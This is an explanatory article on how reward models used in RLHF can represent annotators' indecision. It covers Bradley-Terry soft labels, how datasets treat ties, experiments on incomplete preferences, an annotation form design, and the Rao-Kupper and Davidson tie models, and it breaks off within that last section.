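# Representing annotator indecision in reward models: ties, fuzzy grades and sets of probabilities

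## Reward models and the annotator who cannot decide

A reward model scores how good a response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these scores to further train a language model to do what people want. People find it hard to write down what makes an answer good, but much easier to look at two answers and pick the better one. Developers therefore show annotators a prompt with two responses, ask which is better, and fit the reward model to their choices.

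Indecision is a single annotator's failure or refusal, for any reason, to say which response is better. Most reward models cannot represent it. They give each pair a point preference, which is one exact probability that the first response is better than the second, so someone has to decide how an annotator's indecision affects that number.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual construction, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, starts from a language model and adds a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. The link between these numbers and the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 that converts strengths into chances of winning a contest. If the two responses have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

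P(A better than B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Conversely, a probability p corresponds to a reward gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). Predictions depend only on these gaps, so adding 100 to every reward changes none of them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, that comparisons can identify only differences in reward.

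Training penalises bad predictions. When an annotator chooses A, the penalty is the log-loss, −ln σ(r(A) − r(B)). This is 0.69 if the model scores the two responses equally, 0.13 if it puts A ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it puts B ahead by 2. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset.

Nothing in this arithmetic requires the annotator's answer to be a clean win or loss. A soft label is a training target z between 0 and 1 in place of a hard win or loss, and the penalty becomes

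−z ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − z) ln σ(r(B) − r(A)).

When z = 1, this is the ordinary loss for a choice of A. In general, the slope of the penalty with respect to the reward gap is σ(gap) − z, so the penalty is lowest where the predicted probability equals the label. A label of 0.5 moves the two rewards toward each other. A label of 0.6 for a single pair has the same effect as ten hard votes split six to four.

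A developer can use the finished reward model to steer a language model in two ways. One is to sample many responses and keep the one with the highest score, which depends only on the order of the scores. The other is reinforcement learning, which also depends on the size of the gaps between them. The standard objective is to maximise the expected reward minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model. The divergence measures how far the new model's distribution over responses has moved from the old one, and τ sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. At the exact optimum, the odds of producing response A rather than response B are the original odds multiplied by e^(gap/τ), where the gap is A's reward minus B's. When τ is small, even a modest gap changes those odds greatly.

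### Ten annotators and one pair

Suppose ten annotators compare two answers to the same question. Answer A is accurate but curt, and answer B is kind but slightly wrong. Four annotators choose A, two choose B, and four cannot decide. The table shows what a Bradley-Terry model would learn from this pair under different ways of handling the undecided annotators. The last column gives the factor by which the odds of A over B would change at the optimum, with τ set to 0.1 for illustration.

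| Treatment of the four undecided | P(A better) | Reward gap | Change in odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 4/6 = 0.67 | ln 2 = 0.69 | × 1,024 |
| Half a vote each way | 6/10 = 0.60 | ln 1.5 = 0.41 | × 58 |
| All four to B | 4/10 = 0.40 | −0.41 | ÷ 58 |
| All four to A | 8/10 = 0.80 | ln 4 = 1.39 | × about 1 million |

Dropping the undecided annotators adds nothing to the data, but it gives the same probability as assuming that they favour A by two to one, as the decided annotators do. Counting them as half votes amounts to assuming that they favour neither answer. Neither assumption is based on anything observed. If the undecided could have gone either way, the ten answers show only that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.8, a range that includes values below 0.5, where B is the better answer.

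This range is separate from sampling error. With only ten annotators, sampling error alone would make any of the figures above unreliable. If ten thousand annotators answered in the same proportions, that error would nearly vanish, but the range would still run from 0.4 to 0.8.

The last column overstates the effect of one pair, because in practice training stops well short of the optimum and a reward model shares its parameters across many pairs. That sharing is also why the treatment of indecision matters in practice. If annotators tend to hesitate when accuracy competes with kindness, a rule for undecided answers is in effect also a rule for how much accuracy the language model should trade for kindness.

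### What developers do with an undecided answer

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. People could prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or say they could not compare them. This influential early system stored pairs marked equally good with a 50/50 label and left out pairs that people could not compare, a distinction that many later systems lost. The result for the ten annotators would then be 0.60 if all four undecided annotators chose "equally good", 0.67 if all four chose "unable to compare", and 0.625 if they split evenly.

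Some robotics work still uses the half vote. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024), a method for teaching a robot to move among people, records each preference as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trains on the same soft-label loss. Developers of large language models have more often asked annotators to pick a winner and then rate how strongly they prefer it. In Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023), the weakest of four grades was "Negligibly Better / Unsure". That label covers both annotators who think the responses hardly differ and annotators who do not know which is better. Meta used the grades to train the reward model towards a wider gap between rewards when the preference was stronger. This helped on pairs that were easy to separate, but a larger margin made the reward model worse on similar ones.

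Meta used a simpler method for its next generation of models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators graded their preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other, and the team trained only on pairs with the top two grades. It discarded the rest because it considered the responses too similar. If an annotator hesitated for a minute over A and B and then chose "marginally better", that comparison had no effect on the reward model. Discarding such pairs is reasonable if the responses are near-duplicates, because there is little to learn from them. It is much less reasonable for a pair like A and B, where the responses are very different and the annotator hesitates because each has large advantages over the other.

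Other developers don't let annotators record a tie. Lambert describes an early eight-point scale for language models that ruled out ties by having an even number of steps, and notes that the developers still reduced the answers to a winner and a loser for training. A current example is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five annotators judged each pair on six grades, from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. They could also answer that neither response was valid, and the team removed any pair that received even one such answer. For the remaining pairs, the team kept the three annotations closest to one another, discarded the pair if even these were far apart, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number.

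Some of the averages rounded to zero, and the dataset records these pairs as "A = B". Annotators had no option to call two responses equal, so the zeros come from slight preferences in opposite directions. The NVIDIA team released these pairs but left them out of reward-model training. The grades also may not measure the responses alone. Grades on general, scientific and coding prompts clustered around a clear preference one way or the other, while those on multilingual prompts clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies managing the annotators may have trained them to grade differently, though they also consider another explanation, that the multilingual prompts were easier.

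Ties can be common when the annotation form permits them. MultiPref is a dataset with four annotations for each pair, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. Ties make up 26.32% of the annotations in the version that *ResponseRank* (2025) used to test a method for learning the strength of preferences. *ResponseRank* ignored ties in both training and evaluation. Ignoring them in evaluation matters because a test set without ties cannot show whether a reward model is overconfident on the pairs that people found hard.

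Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, argue that discarding ties wastes paid annotations, and that merging "slightly better" with "better" wastes information. They trained two small reward models on 32,768 pairs each, varied the share of pairs with a "same as" label of 0.5, and tested the results on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. Including ties produced only a small and inconsistent gain in accuracy. With no ties, the model built on Llama scored 76.6% and the one built on Gemma 83.2%. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the scores were 76.7% and 84.9%. With half tied, both models scored slightly lower than they had with no ties.

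The probabilities themselves improved much more. Measured against reference probabilities, the log-loss of the Llama-based model fell from 1.04 without ties to 0.33 when a quarter of the pairs were tied. When all the pairs were tied, training collapsed, and both models ended with a log-loss of 0.693 (ln 2), which is what a model gets by assigning every pair a probability of 0.5.

These results give only limited support for half votes. The theory behind them requires the mean label across the population to equal the true probability that A is better. The experiments met this condition by construction, because the labels were generated from reference probabilities supplied by a larger reward model. Labels from people may not meet it. If the four undecided annotators would lean towards B when pressed, the average with half votes is wrong, and more data will only bring the reward model's estimate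 closer to that wrong value.

Many open pipelines of 2025 and 2026 avoid the problem by asking fewer people. Lambert reports that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes open Bradley-Terry reward models trained on 26 million pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response. People verified a small part of the data. For the rest, the developers compared the existing labels with the preferences of reward models and language-model judges. They also tried flipping the labels on pairs that had failed this check and adding them back, which raised the model's scores on all seven of their benchmarks. The pipeline can keep a pair's label, flip it or discard the pair, but it has no way to mark the pair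 as undecided.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open language models and how one of its preference datasets was built without comparing answers. For each prompt, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. The developers then trained the language model directly on these pairs, using a variant of the Bradley-Terry loss that needs no separate reward model. Because nobody compares the two answers, no indecision can arise. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that labels from model size worked about as well as labels from GPT-4o on most benchmarks. The method suits reasoning and mathematics, where a larger model is usually better, but model size can't determine whether a curt, true answer is better than a kind, mistaken one.

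Evaluation has accommodated indecision better than training has. Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, has offered a tie button. In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose "Tie" for two equally good responses and, separately, "Both bad / cannot judge". The second option combines two different situations, but the form at least restores the distinction Christiano and colleagues made in 2017 between a tie and an inability to judge.

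### What there is to record

"No clear winner" can refer to disagreement, indifference, incomparability or indecision. Annotators disagree when they give different answers on the same pair, which can happen even if none of them is undecided, as when four confidently choose A and two confidently choose B. Indifference is the judgement that two responses are equally good. Incomparability is the judgement that neither response is better and that they are not equally good either, as someone might judge when one is more accurate and the other is kinder. Indecision may reflect indifference, incomparability or ignorance of which answer is correct. A label of 0.5 can stand for any of these, and an even split among confident annotators produces the same number.

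Three alternatives would keep more of what the ten annotators said:

- A tie model adds a third outcome to the Bradley-Terry model, and would record a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for a tie.
- A fuzzy grade would record the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a vague description such as "A is clearly better" applies to the pair, say 0.5, with no claim about how often people choose A.
- A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent an uncertain judgement, and here it would record every probability from 0.4 to 0.8 that A is better.

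Of the three representations, the tie model requires the least change to a reward model, since it still produces exact probabilities and still trains on a log-loss. But it treats "tie" as one more answer that annotators give, which is an odd way to describe someone who could not give an answer. Developers who use fuzzy grades have to explain what the numbers mean if they are not probabilities. The credal set makes the fewest assumptions about the four undecided annotators, but a range from 0.4 to 0.8 leaves open whether training should push the language model towards A or towards B, so the developer needs a further rule for choosing.

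## Finding out what an undecided answer means

Four of the ten annotators could not choose between answer A, which is accurate but curt, and answer B, which is kind but slightly wrong. A developer cannot tell from this alone whether to record a tie, a grade or a range, because people hesitate for at least six reasons. What helps one annotator decide may not help another.

| Reason for hesitating | What the annotator might think | What would end the hesitation |
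|---|---|---|
| Equal value | The two are exactly as good as each other | Any noticeable improvement to either |
| Difference too small to notice | They look the same to me | A larger difference or a closer look |
| Conflict between criteria | A is more accurate and B is kinder | A large improvement, or a rule for weighing accuracy against kindness |
| Both bad or both good | I would send neither, or I would send either | A question that asks only which is better |
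| Missing knowledge | I can't tell whether B's claim is true | The missing fact |
| Unwillingness to take responsibility | This should not be up to me | Someone else who takes the decision |

Psychologists have documented several reasons why people decline to choose. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) draws on studies of shoppers who buy nothing when no product is good enough, people who avoid choosing between two highly valued options because the choice is upsetting, and people who turn down moral decisions because they "do not want to play god". An annotator can also have more than one reason. For example, someone who can't check a claim in response B may also not want to be the person who approves it.

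### Improving one answer slightly

The small-improvement test shows whether an undecided person regards two options as exactly equal. It comes from philosophy, where Joseph Raz used it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and Ruth Chang in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002). Suppose someone can't say whether they would be better off as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice. Usually the person still can't decide, so the careers were not equal. Caspar Hare, in "Take the Sugar" (2010), calls such a person insensitive to mild sweetening.

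Raz concludes that the two careers are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable but "on a par", which is different from being equally good. This dispute matters little for annotation, because on both views neither option is better and the two are not equally good. McElfresh and colleagues cite Chang's paper as a source on differences too small to notice, but parity is closer to a conflict between criteria, because options on a par can differ greatly.

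To run the test on A and B, a developer needs a slightly better version of each. Let A+ be A with one warmer sentence, and B+ be B without a redundant paragraph. The annotator then makes four comparisons:

1. A+ against A, and B+ against B. If the annotator does not prefer the edited version, the edit was too small or was not an improvement, and the test stops there.
2. A+ against B, and B+ against A.

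An annotator who thought A and B were equal should now prefer A+ to B and B+ to A. One who prefers A+ to B but is still undecided between B+ and A probably already leaned towards A. One who is still undecided in both cases did not think A and B were equal.

That last result does not prove incomparability. An annotator who doesn't know whether B's claim is true may still be sure that one of the two answers is better, and a warmer sentence in A won't tell them which. People also notice a small edit between two nearly identical texts more easily than an equally small difference between two unlike ones. The test can rule out indifference, but a developer who wants to rule out ignorance has to supply the missing fact and ask again.

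Economists have run a version of the test with money. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) offered people 21 choices between two urns, each of which paid €15 if the ball drawn had the person's chosen colour. One urn always held 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. The other held a known mixture, which went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. People could also answer "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device then chose for them. Someone who finds the urns equal at one step should have a preference at the next, because the known urn has become better or worse. Most models of complete preferences therefore allow the indifferent answer at most once.

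Of the 35 people in the main analysis, 48% answered "indifferent" at least twice. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment of €7.50, 90% gave that answer at most once. This suggests that people could notice a difference of five balls, and that the unknown mixture kept them undecided. It also shows that annotators will press a button marked "indifferent" when they are not indifferent, if it is the only way to avoid choosing.

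Some people choose a coin-flip option because they like randomising rather than because they are undecided. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), reports a further experiment on the people who showed this pattern. About half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomise between the urns, and the behaviour of the rest fitted both descriptions.

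Larger improvements can measure how undecided someone is. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own life with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations. The aim was to find the range of incomes that, combined with perfect health and social relations, a person ranks neither above nor below their own situation. Respondents could answer "don't know", and the 26% who did also took longer to respond, which suggests that they found the comparisons difficult rather than clicked carelessly. For response pairs, the corresponding measure is the smallest improvement that ends the hesitation, and finding it takes several edited versions of one response.

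### Votes on who should get a kidney

McElfresh and colleagues tested directly whether an undecided answer can count as half a vote for each option. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. In their first study, 62 people could answer "flip a coin" and 60 others had to choose a patient. Both groups saw the same 15 pairs.

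Across all pairs, the group with the coin gave 581 votes to the more popular patient, 74 to the less popular patient and 275 to the coin. The group without the coin gave 751 votes to the more popular patient and 149 to the less popular one. The more popular patient in each pair was the same in both groups, so the treatments differ only in the size of the majority.

| Treatment of the undecided | Votes for the more popular patient | Share |
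|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 581 of 655 | 88.7% |
| Half a vote each way | 718.5 of 930 | 77.3% |
| All to the less popular patient | 581 of 930 | 62.5% |
| All to the more popular patient | 856 of 930 | 92.0% |
| No coin offered | 751 of 900 | 83.4% |

Dropping the undecided votes overstates the majority found under forced choice, and counting them as half votes understates it. If the two groups were alike, about 71% of the undecided votes would have gone to the more popular patient under forced choice. Half votes give that patient 50% of them, and dropping them has the same effect as giving that patient 88.7%.

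No single correction would work for every pair, either. On one question, 22 people chose the more popular patient, 5 chose the other and 35 chose the coin, while the forced group split 54 to 6. By the same arithmetic, nearly all the undecided people would have followed the majority. On another question, the votes were 48, 2 and 12 and the forced group split 50 to 10, so fewer than a third of the undecided people would have followed the majority. These estimates are rough because each group had only about 60 people, but the difference between them is large.

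McElfresh and colleagues reject, at the 1% level, both dropping undecided answers and counting them as half votes. Their test treats the pooled votes as independent, though each person cast up to 15. If the correlation between answers from the same person were 0.15, the variance would roughly triple (1 + 14 × 0.15 = 3.1), and the result against half votes would not be significant even at the 5% level. The evidence is suggestive, but analyzing the votes by person would be a better test.

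Forced votes can hide people's view that a difference is too small to decide a case. When the only difference between two patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was allowed. They could see the difference, but apparently did not think it should decide who gets a kidney. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the forced votes would learn a large reward gap from a difference that most people thought too slight to act on.

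### Five explanations compared

For their second study, McElfresh and colleagues turned reasons for hesitating into models that predict answers. Each model scores three answers (choosing the first patient, choosing the second and staying undecided), and the probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. A patient's utility u is a weighted sum of age, drinking and dependants, and a threshold λ controls how readily the respondent hesitates. In the simplest model, the score for choosing patient i over patient j is u(i) − u(j), and the score for staying undecided is λ.

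In the study, 132 people had the coin option, and each answered 40 randomly generated questions. The researchers set aside the 26 who never used the coin. They fitted every model to half of each remaining person's answers and tested it on the other half. The table covers these 106 people. Lower log-loss is better, and giving the three answers equal probability yields 1.10.

| Model | The person hesitates when | Best fit for | Median log-loss on test answers |
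|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | The utilities are close | 29 people | 0.85 |
| Max-δ | The utilities are far apart | 11 | 0.90 |
| Min-U | Both utilities are low | 8 | 0.88 |
| Max-U | Both utilities are high | 22 | 0.83 |
| Dom | Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 | 0.95 |
| Standard logit | (baseline) | 5 | 0.90 |
| Small neural network | (baseline) | 30 | 1.15 |
| Random answers | (baseline) | 1 | 1.10 |

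Closeness explains the indecision of only 27% of people, though that is more than any of the other four reasons. The next best, Max-U, describes people who hesitate because both patients seem deserving. An undecided answer of that kind carries information about the level of both utilities, but a Bradley-Terry reward model learns only from the gap between them.

Dom, the model of conflict between criteria, was not the best fit for any of the 106 people and was among the top three for only 12. It also had a higher log-loss than the other four models when the researchers modelled whole groups. These results count against reading every undecided answer as incomparability.

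It is weaker evidence against incomparability in general, because Dom is an extreme model of conflict. Dom scores a patient only by the feature on which that patient compares worst, so a huge advantage in age can't make up for a slight disadvantage in drinking. With three random features and no ties, one patient beats the other on all three only a quarter of the time. People may well feel torn when the advantages on each side are large, and decide easily when one side's are small. McElfresh and colleagues note that other conflict models are possible, but they did not test one that works this way.

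The differences in fit are also modest, and each fit uses 20 answers. Max-δ, in which people hesitate because one option is much better, did surprisingly well, and nobody has convincingly explained why. The study is stronger evidence that people hesitate for different reasons than for exactly how common each reason is.

Language models are a poor substitute for these people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put kidney questions to nine models from 2024 and 2025. The models rarely used the coin when it was available. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though much less than people did. The researchers then replaced the coin with options such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording made two models somewhat more or less hesitant, but indecision stayed rare throughout. Pipelines that use AI feedback instead of annotators may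 therefore lose most of the indecision before anyone can choose how to represent it.

Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 answers from the earlier study. The models began to express indecision, but more than 60% of their undecided answers came in cases where the person had decided, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had not. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable because the training prompts described the patients but not the person answering, so even a perfect model of the population couldn't tell which individual would be undecided.

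### How a conflicted person looks when forced to choose

Most preference data come from forms without an undecided option, so it helps to know what indecision looks like in forced choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) includes a result about a person who has two criteria, such as accuracy and kindness, but no fixed way to trade them off.

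Let d₁ and d₂ be A's leads over B on the first and second criteria, negative where B is ahead. Someone who has to choose puts a weight w on the first criterion and 1 − w on the second, and picks A if w·d₁ + (1 − w)·d₂ is positive. Benavoli and colleagues assume that w changes from one choice to the next, following a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1, with mean t and a strength s that is higher for more consistent people. When s is large, the standard deviation of w is close to τ = √(t(1 − t)/s).

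The weighted lead equals d₂ + w(d₁ − d₂). Its mean is therefore t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂, and its standard deviation is τ·|d₁ − d₂|. Replacing the Beta curve with a normal one of the same mean and spread gives

P(A chosen) ≈ Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / [τ·|d₁ − d₂|] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is the formula for a noisy chooser with a single utility, except that the noise grows with the conflict between the criteria. A developer who sees only the choices would take a perfectly reasonable but conflicted annotator for a careless one.

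Suppose t = 0.5, τ = 0.1, and A leads by 2 on accuracy and trails by 2 on kindness. The mean lead is zero, so the annotator picks each answer half the time, as they would in a true tie. If A improves by 0.2 on both criteria, the leads become 2.2 and −1.8, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The annotator then picks A with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. If the answers had been tied on both criteria, the same improvement would have made the annotator pick A every time. The last column shows the reward gap that a Bradley-Terry model would infer from each probability.

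| Leads before the improvement | A chosen after it | Inferred reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 100% | No finite value |
| +1 and −1 | 84% | 1.67 |
| +2 and −2 | 69% | 0.81 |
| +4 and −4 | 60% | 0.40 |

All four improvements are equally large, but the reward model would credit them with different amounts depending on how torn the annotator was.

An annotator with a single criterion and poor perception of small differences could also produce the 69%. Comparing A+ with A helps to separate the two cases. The conflicted annotator always picks A+, because it is better on both criteria. If noise is constant, as is usually assumed, the annotator with poor perception again picks A+ only 69% of the time. In practice, small edits to one text are easier to spot, so the contrast will be weaker.

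Benavoli and colleagues use the result in an argument about when AI systems should defer to people, and conclude that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start". The lemma alone can't support so strong a claim, because it shows what forced choices would look like if people's weights shifted but not how often they shift.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, had more than 1,300 people compare simple monetary gambles, with separate answers for indifference and for not knowing which they preferred. In the main sample, 39% said at least once that they didn't know, but they said so in only about 3% of comparisons. These answers took the longest and tended to involve gambles that were far apart, which is more consistent with conflict than with differences too small to notice.

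The same people also compared the same gambles without either option. Violations of transitivity, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, became far more common, and indifference and indecision explained about a third of them. Between the two rounds, 95% of people reversed at least one strict preference. Reversals were most common on the questions where other people said they didn't know. Shifting weights would produce roughly this pattern, but ordinary mistakes on hard questions could too.

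Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices should approximate people's tastes well in simple experiments, since indecision was rare. But response pairs are seldom that simple, and when the researchers made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of people who said at least once that they didn't know rose from 39% to 76%.

Two other experiments bear on what these lapses mean. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compared people who had to choose with people who could defer. Most of those who sometimes deferred were consistent when they did choose, and a model with transitive but incomplete preferences described them better than ordinary utility maximisation. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), however, found both incomplete and intransitive preferences in the same data. That is a problem for models in which a person has several utility functions and prefers an option only if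 all of them agree, because preferences in those models are transitive.

The experiments also give conflicting evidence about whether more information would help. In Cettolin and Riedl's study, most of the indecision disappeared when the unknown urn was removed. Nielsen and Rigotti told some participants the exact probabilities, and just as many people expressed indecision at least once. They infer that most of it came from unsettled tastes and that more information would not resolve it. The difference may come from the tasks. A sure payment is easy to place on a scale of rising odds, while two gambles can each be better in a different outcome. Annotators face both situations, so the form has to include a question about which one they are in.

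### Answers with no preference behind them

Some people give an answer even when they could say "I don't know". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much annotation data contains such answers. They distinguish genuine preferences from answers with no preference behind them, preferences that people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention, and errors such as misreading the task.

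Ghafouri and colleagues drew their evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these (57%) as having no preference behind them and 14 as preferences made on the spot. Because the cases were selected for inconsistency, these shares don't apply to annotations in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement about which content could support a real preference.

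Wording had large effects too. In PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, annotators rated pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

The inconsistency does not cancel out, because less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the lower ratings as a bias towards leniency, but leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model. Part of the difference could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

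Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the annotators weren't just inattentive, because the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording. Whatever the cause, annotators can't be relied on to report their own indecision, so a form has to repeat some pairs that they seemed sure about. Repetition won't catch everything, since someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be perfectly consistent while answering a different question from everyone else.

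### An annotation form

These findings suggest a form with more than one way to be undecided, and a few follow-up questions that only some pairs receive.

| Part of the form | What it separates | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| "Equally good" and "I can't say which is better" as two answers | Indifference from other indecision | An easy way out for annotators in a hurry |
| After "I can't say", a reason: each has an important advantage, I lack knowledge, I see no real difference, or I shouldn't decide this | Conflict, ignorance, poor perception and reluctance | One more click on undecided pairs |
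| "Is this answer acceptable?" for each response | Two good answers from two bad ones | Two more clicks on every pair |
| "If you had to choose?" on a random share of undecided pairs | An even split from a hidden lean | Noisy votes, which need a label of their own |

The form should not offer a coin flip, because that option appeals to people who like randomising or think it fair. It should also give undecided annotators a choice other than "equally good". Their stated reasons are useful but not conclusive, since people may not know why they hesitate, so researchers should check a sample of those reasons with the small-improvement test.

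Asking about accuracy and kindness separately would remove much of the conflict. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) notes that experimenters can keep preferences complete by narrowing the frame in which people judge. But the developer must then decide how to weigh accuracy against kindness, unless annotators also give an overall verdict.

If "I can't say" is quicker than choosing and pays the same, some annotators will overuse it, and if it pays less they will guess. Nielsen and Rigotti used people's answers to predict what they would choose in a new question, and paid them according to that prediction. They left skipped questions out of the prediction, so people had a reason to skip only when unsure. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a scheme where people choose one or more items from a menu. Those who select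 everything receive a random item at no cost, while those who select some items and later switch to another lose part of their money. Both schemes work because participants receive what they choose. Annotators don't have to use the responses they prefer, so the safest arrangement is probably equal pay for every answer, with the reason question ensuring that "I can't say" is no faster than a choice.

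Two sets of pairs are worth showing to annotators again. The first is a random sample of all pairs, shown later with the responses in reversed order, to find answers that depend on position or don't reflect a stable preference. The second is a sample of undecided pairs for the small-improvement test. If an annotator said they were undecided because they lacked knowledge, supplying the fact or passing the pair to a specialist takes less work than editing the responses.

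Suppose annotators judge 1,000 pairs and are undecided on 300, about the rate in the kidney study. Repeating 50 random pairs adds 50 comparisons. Running the test on 60 of the undecided pairs adds 240 comparisons, four per pair, and requires 120 edited responses. Together, the two steps increase the number of comparisons by 29%. If annotators were undecided on only 100 pairs and the developer tested the same fraction of them, the increase would be 13%.

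If the repeated comparisons are forced choices, one result per pair is weak evidence. An annotator as conflicted as the one in the worked example picks the improved answer 69% of the time, and would pick it eight times in a row about 5% of the time. It takes about eight comparisons to tell such a person from one who saw a true tie. Nobody can judge the same pair eight times without being influenced by their earlier judgments, so the comparisons have to come from several pairs with a similar conflict. The results then describe a type of pair, such as an accurate answer against a kind one, rather than A and B in particular.

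## Modelling indecision as a tie

The Bradley-Terry model only gives the probability that one response is preferred to the other, so it can't represent the answers "equally good" and "I can't say which is better". A tie model adds a probability for these answers. Statisticians developed formulas for two such models, in 1967 and 1970. Since 2024, several groups have applied these formulas to language models.

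### Two formulas

Write a for e^r(A) and b for e^r(B), so that the Bradley-Terry probability of A winning is a / (a + b). Rao and Kupper, in *Ties in Paired-Comparison Experiments* (1967), add a tie parameter θ, which is at least 1:

P(A better) = a / (a + θb)

P(B better) = b / (θa + b)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / [(a + θb)(θa + b)].

The formula follows from assuming that the annotator perceives the reward gap with random noise. The annotator picks the response that seems better if the perceived gap is larger than ln θ, and declares a tie otherwise. The probability that A wins is then σ(r(A) − r(B) − ln θ), which is the Bradley-Terry curve shifted by the threshold. Two responses with equal rewards tie with probability (θ − 1) / (θ + 1), so θ = 1 rules out ties and θ = 3 makes such responses tie half the time.

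Davidson, in a 1970 paper on the same problem, starts from a different requirement. The odds of A winning against B should stay at a to b, however many people declare a tie. He also wants the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. Together these give

P(A better) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)),

and equal responses tie with probability ν / (2 + ν). Some papers write 2ν in place of ν, which halves the reported parameter without changing the model.

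The idea behind Rao and Kupper's threshold goes back to the just-noticeable difference in psychology, the smallest difference a person can detect. R. Duncan Luce built a theory of preference on it in "Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination" (1956). His example is a long row of coffee cups, each with a hundredth of a lump more sugar than the one before. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so judges them equally good, but may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. "Equally good" is therefore intransitive, even though the drinker's tastes are orderly. In Luce's theory, someone prefers X to Y exactly when X's utility exceeds Y's by more than a fixed threshold. Rao and Kupper's model is a noisy version of this, with ln θ as the threshold.

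A tie in this model means that the annotator could not perceive a difference, which is only one of the reasons for hesitating described in the previous section.

### The ten annotators again

If all four undecided answers count as ties, each model can exactly match the shares of 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for a tie, because it has two free parameters. The last column again uses τ = 0.1.

| Model | Tie parameter | Reward gap | Change in odds of A over B |
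|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | ν = 1.41 | 0.69 | × 1,024 |
| Rao-Kupper | θ = 2.45 | 0.49 | × 135 |
| Bradley-Terry with half votes | none | 0.41 | × 58 |

On a single pair, Davidson's gap depends only on the ratio of wins, so a developer who drops the ties gets the same gap. Rao and Kupper's gap is smaller because their threshold turns close calls into ties, which removes proportionally more of the weaker response's wins. Under their model, a fairly small difference can therefore produce four wins to two. Both models fit the ten answers equally well, so these answers cannot show which gap is right.

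In practice a developer fits one tie parameter to the whole dataset, which changes the results. The table uses the same ten answers but fixes the tie parameter at values that might result from fitting it to other pairs as well.

| How often equal responses tie | Davidson gap | Rao-Kupper gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| About 42%, this pair's own fit | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 67% | 1.20 | 0.81 |

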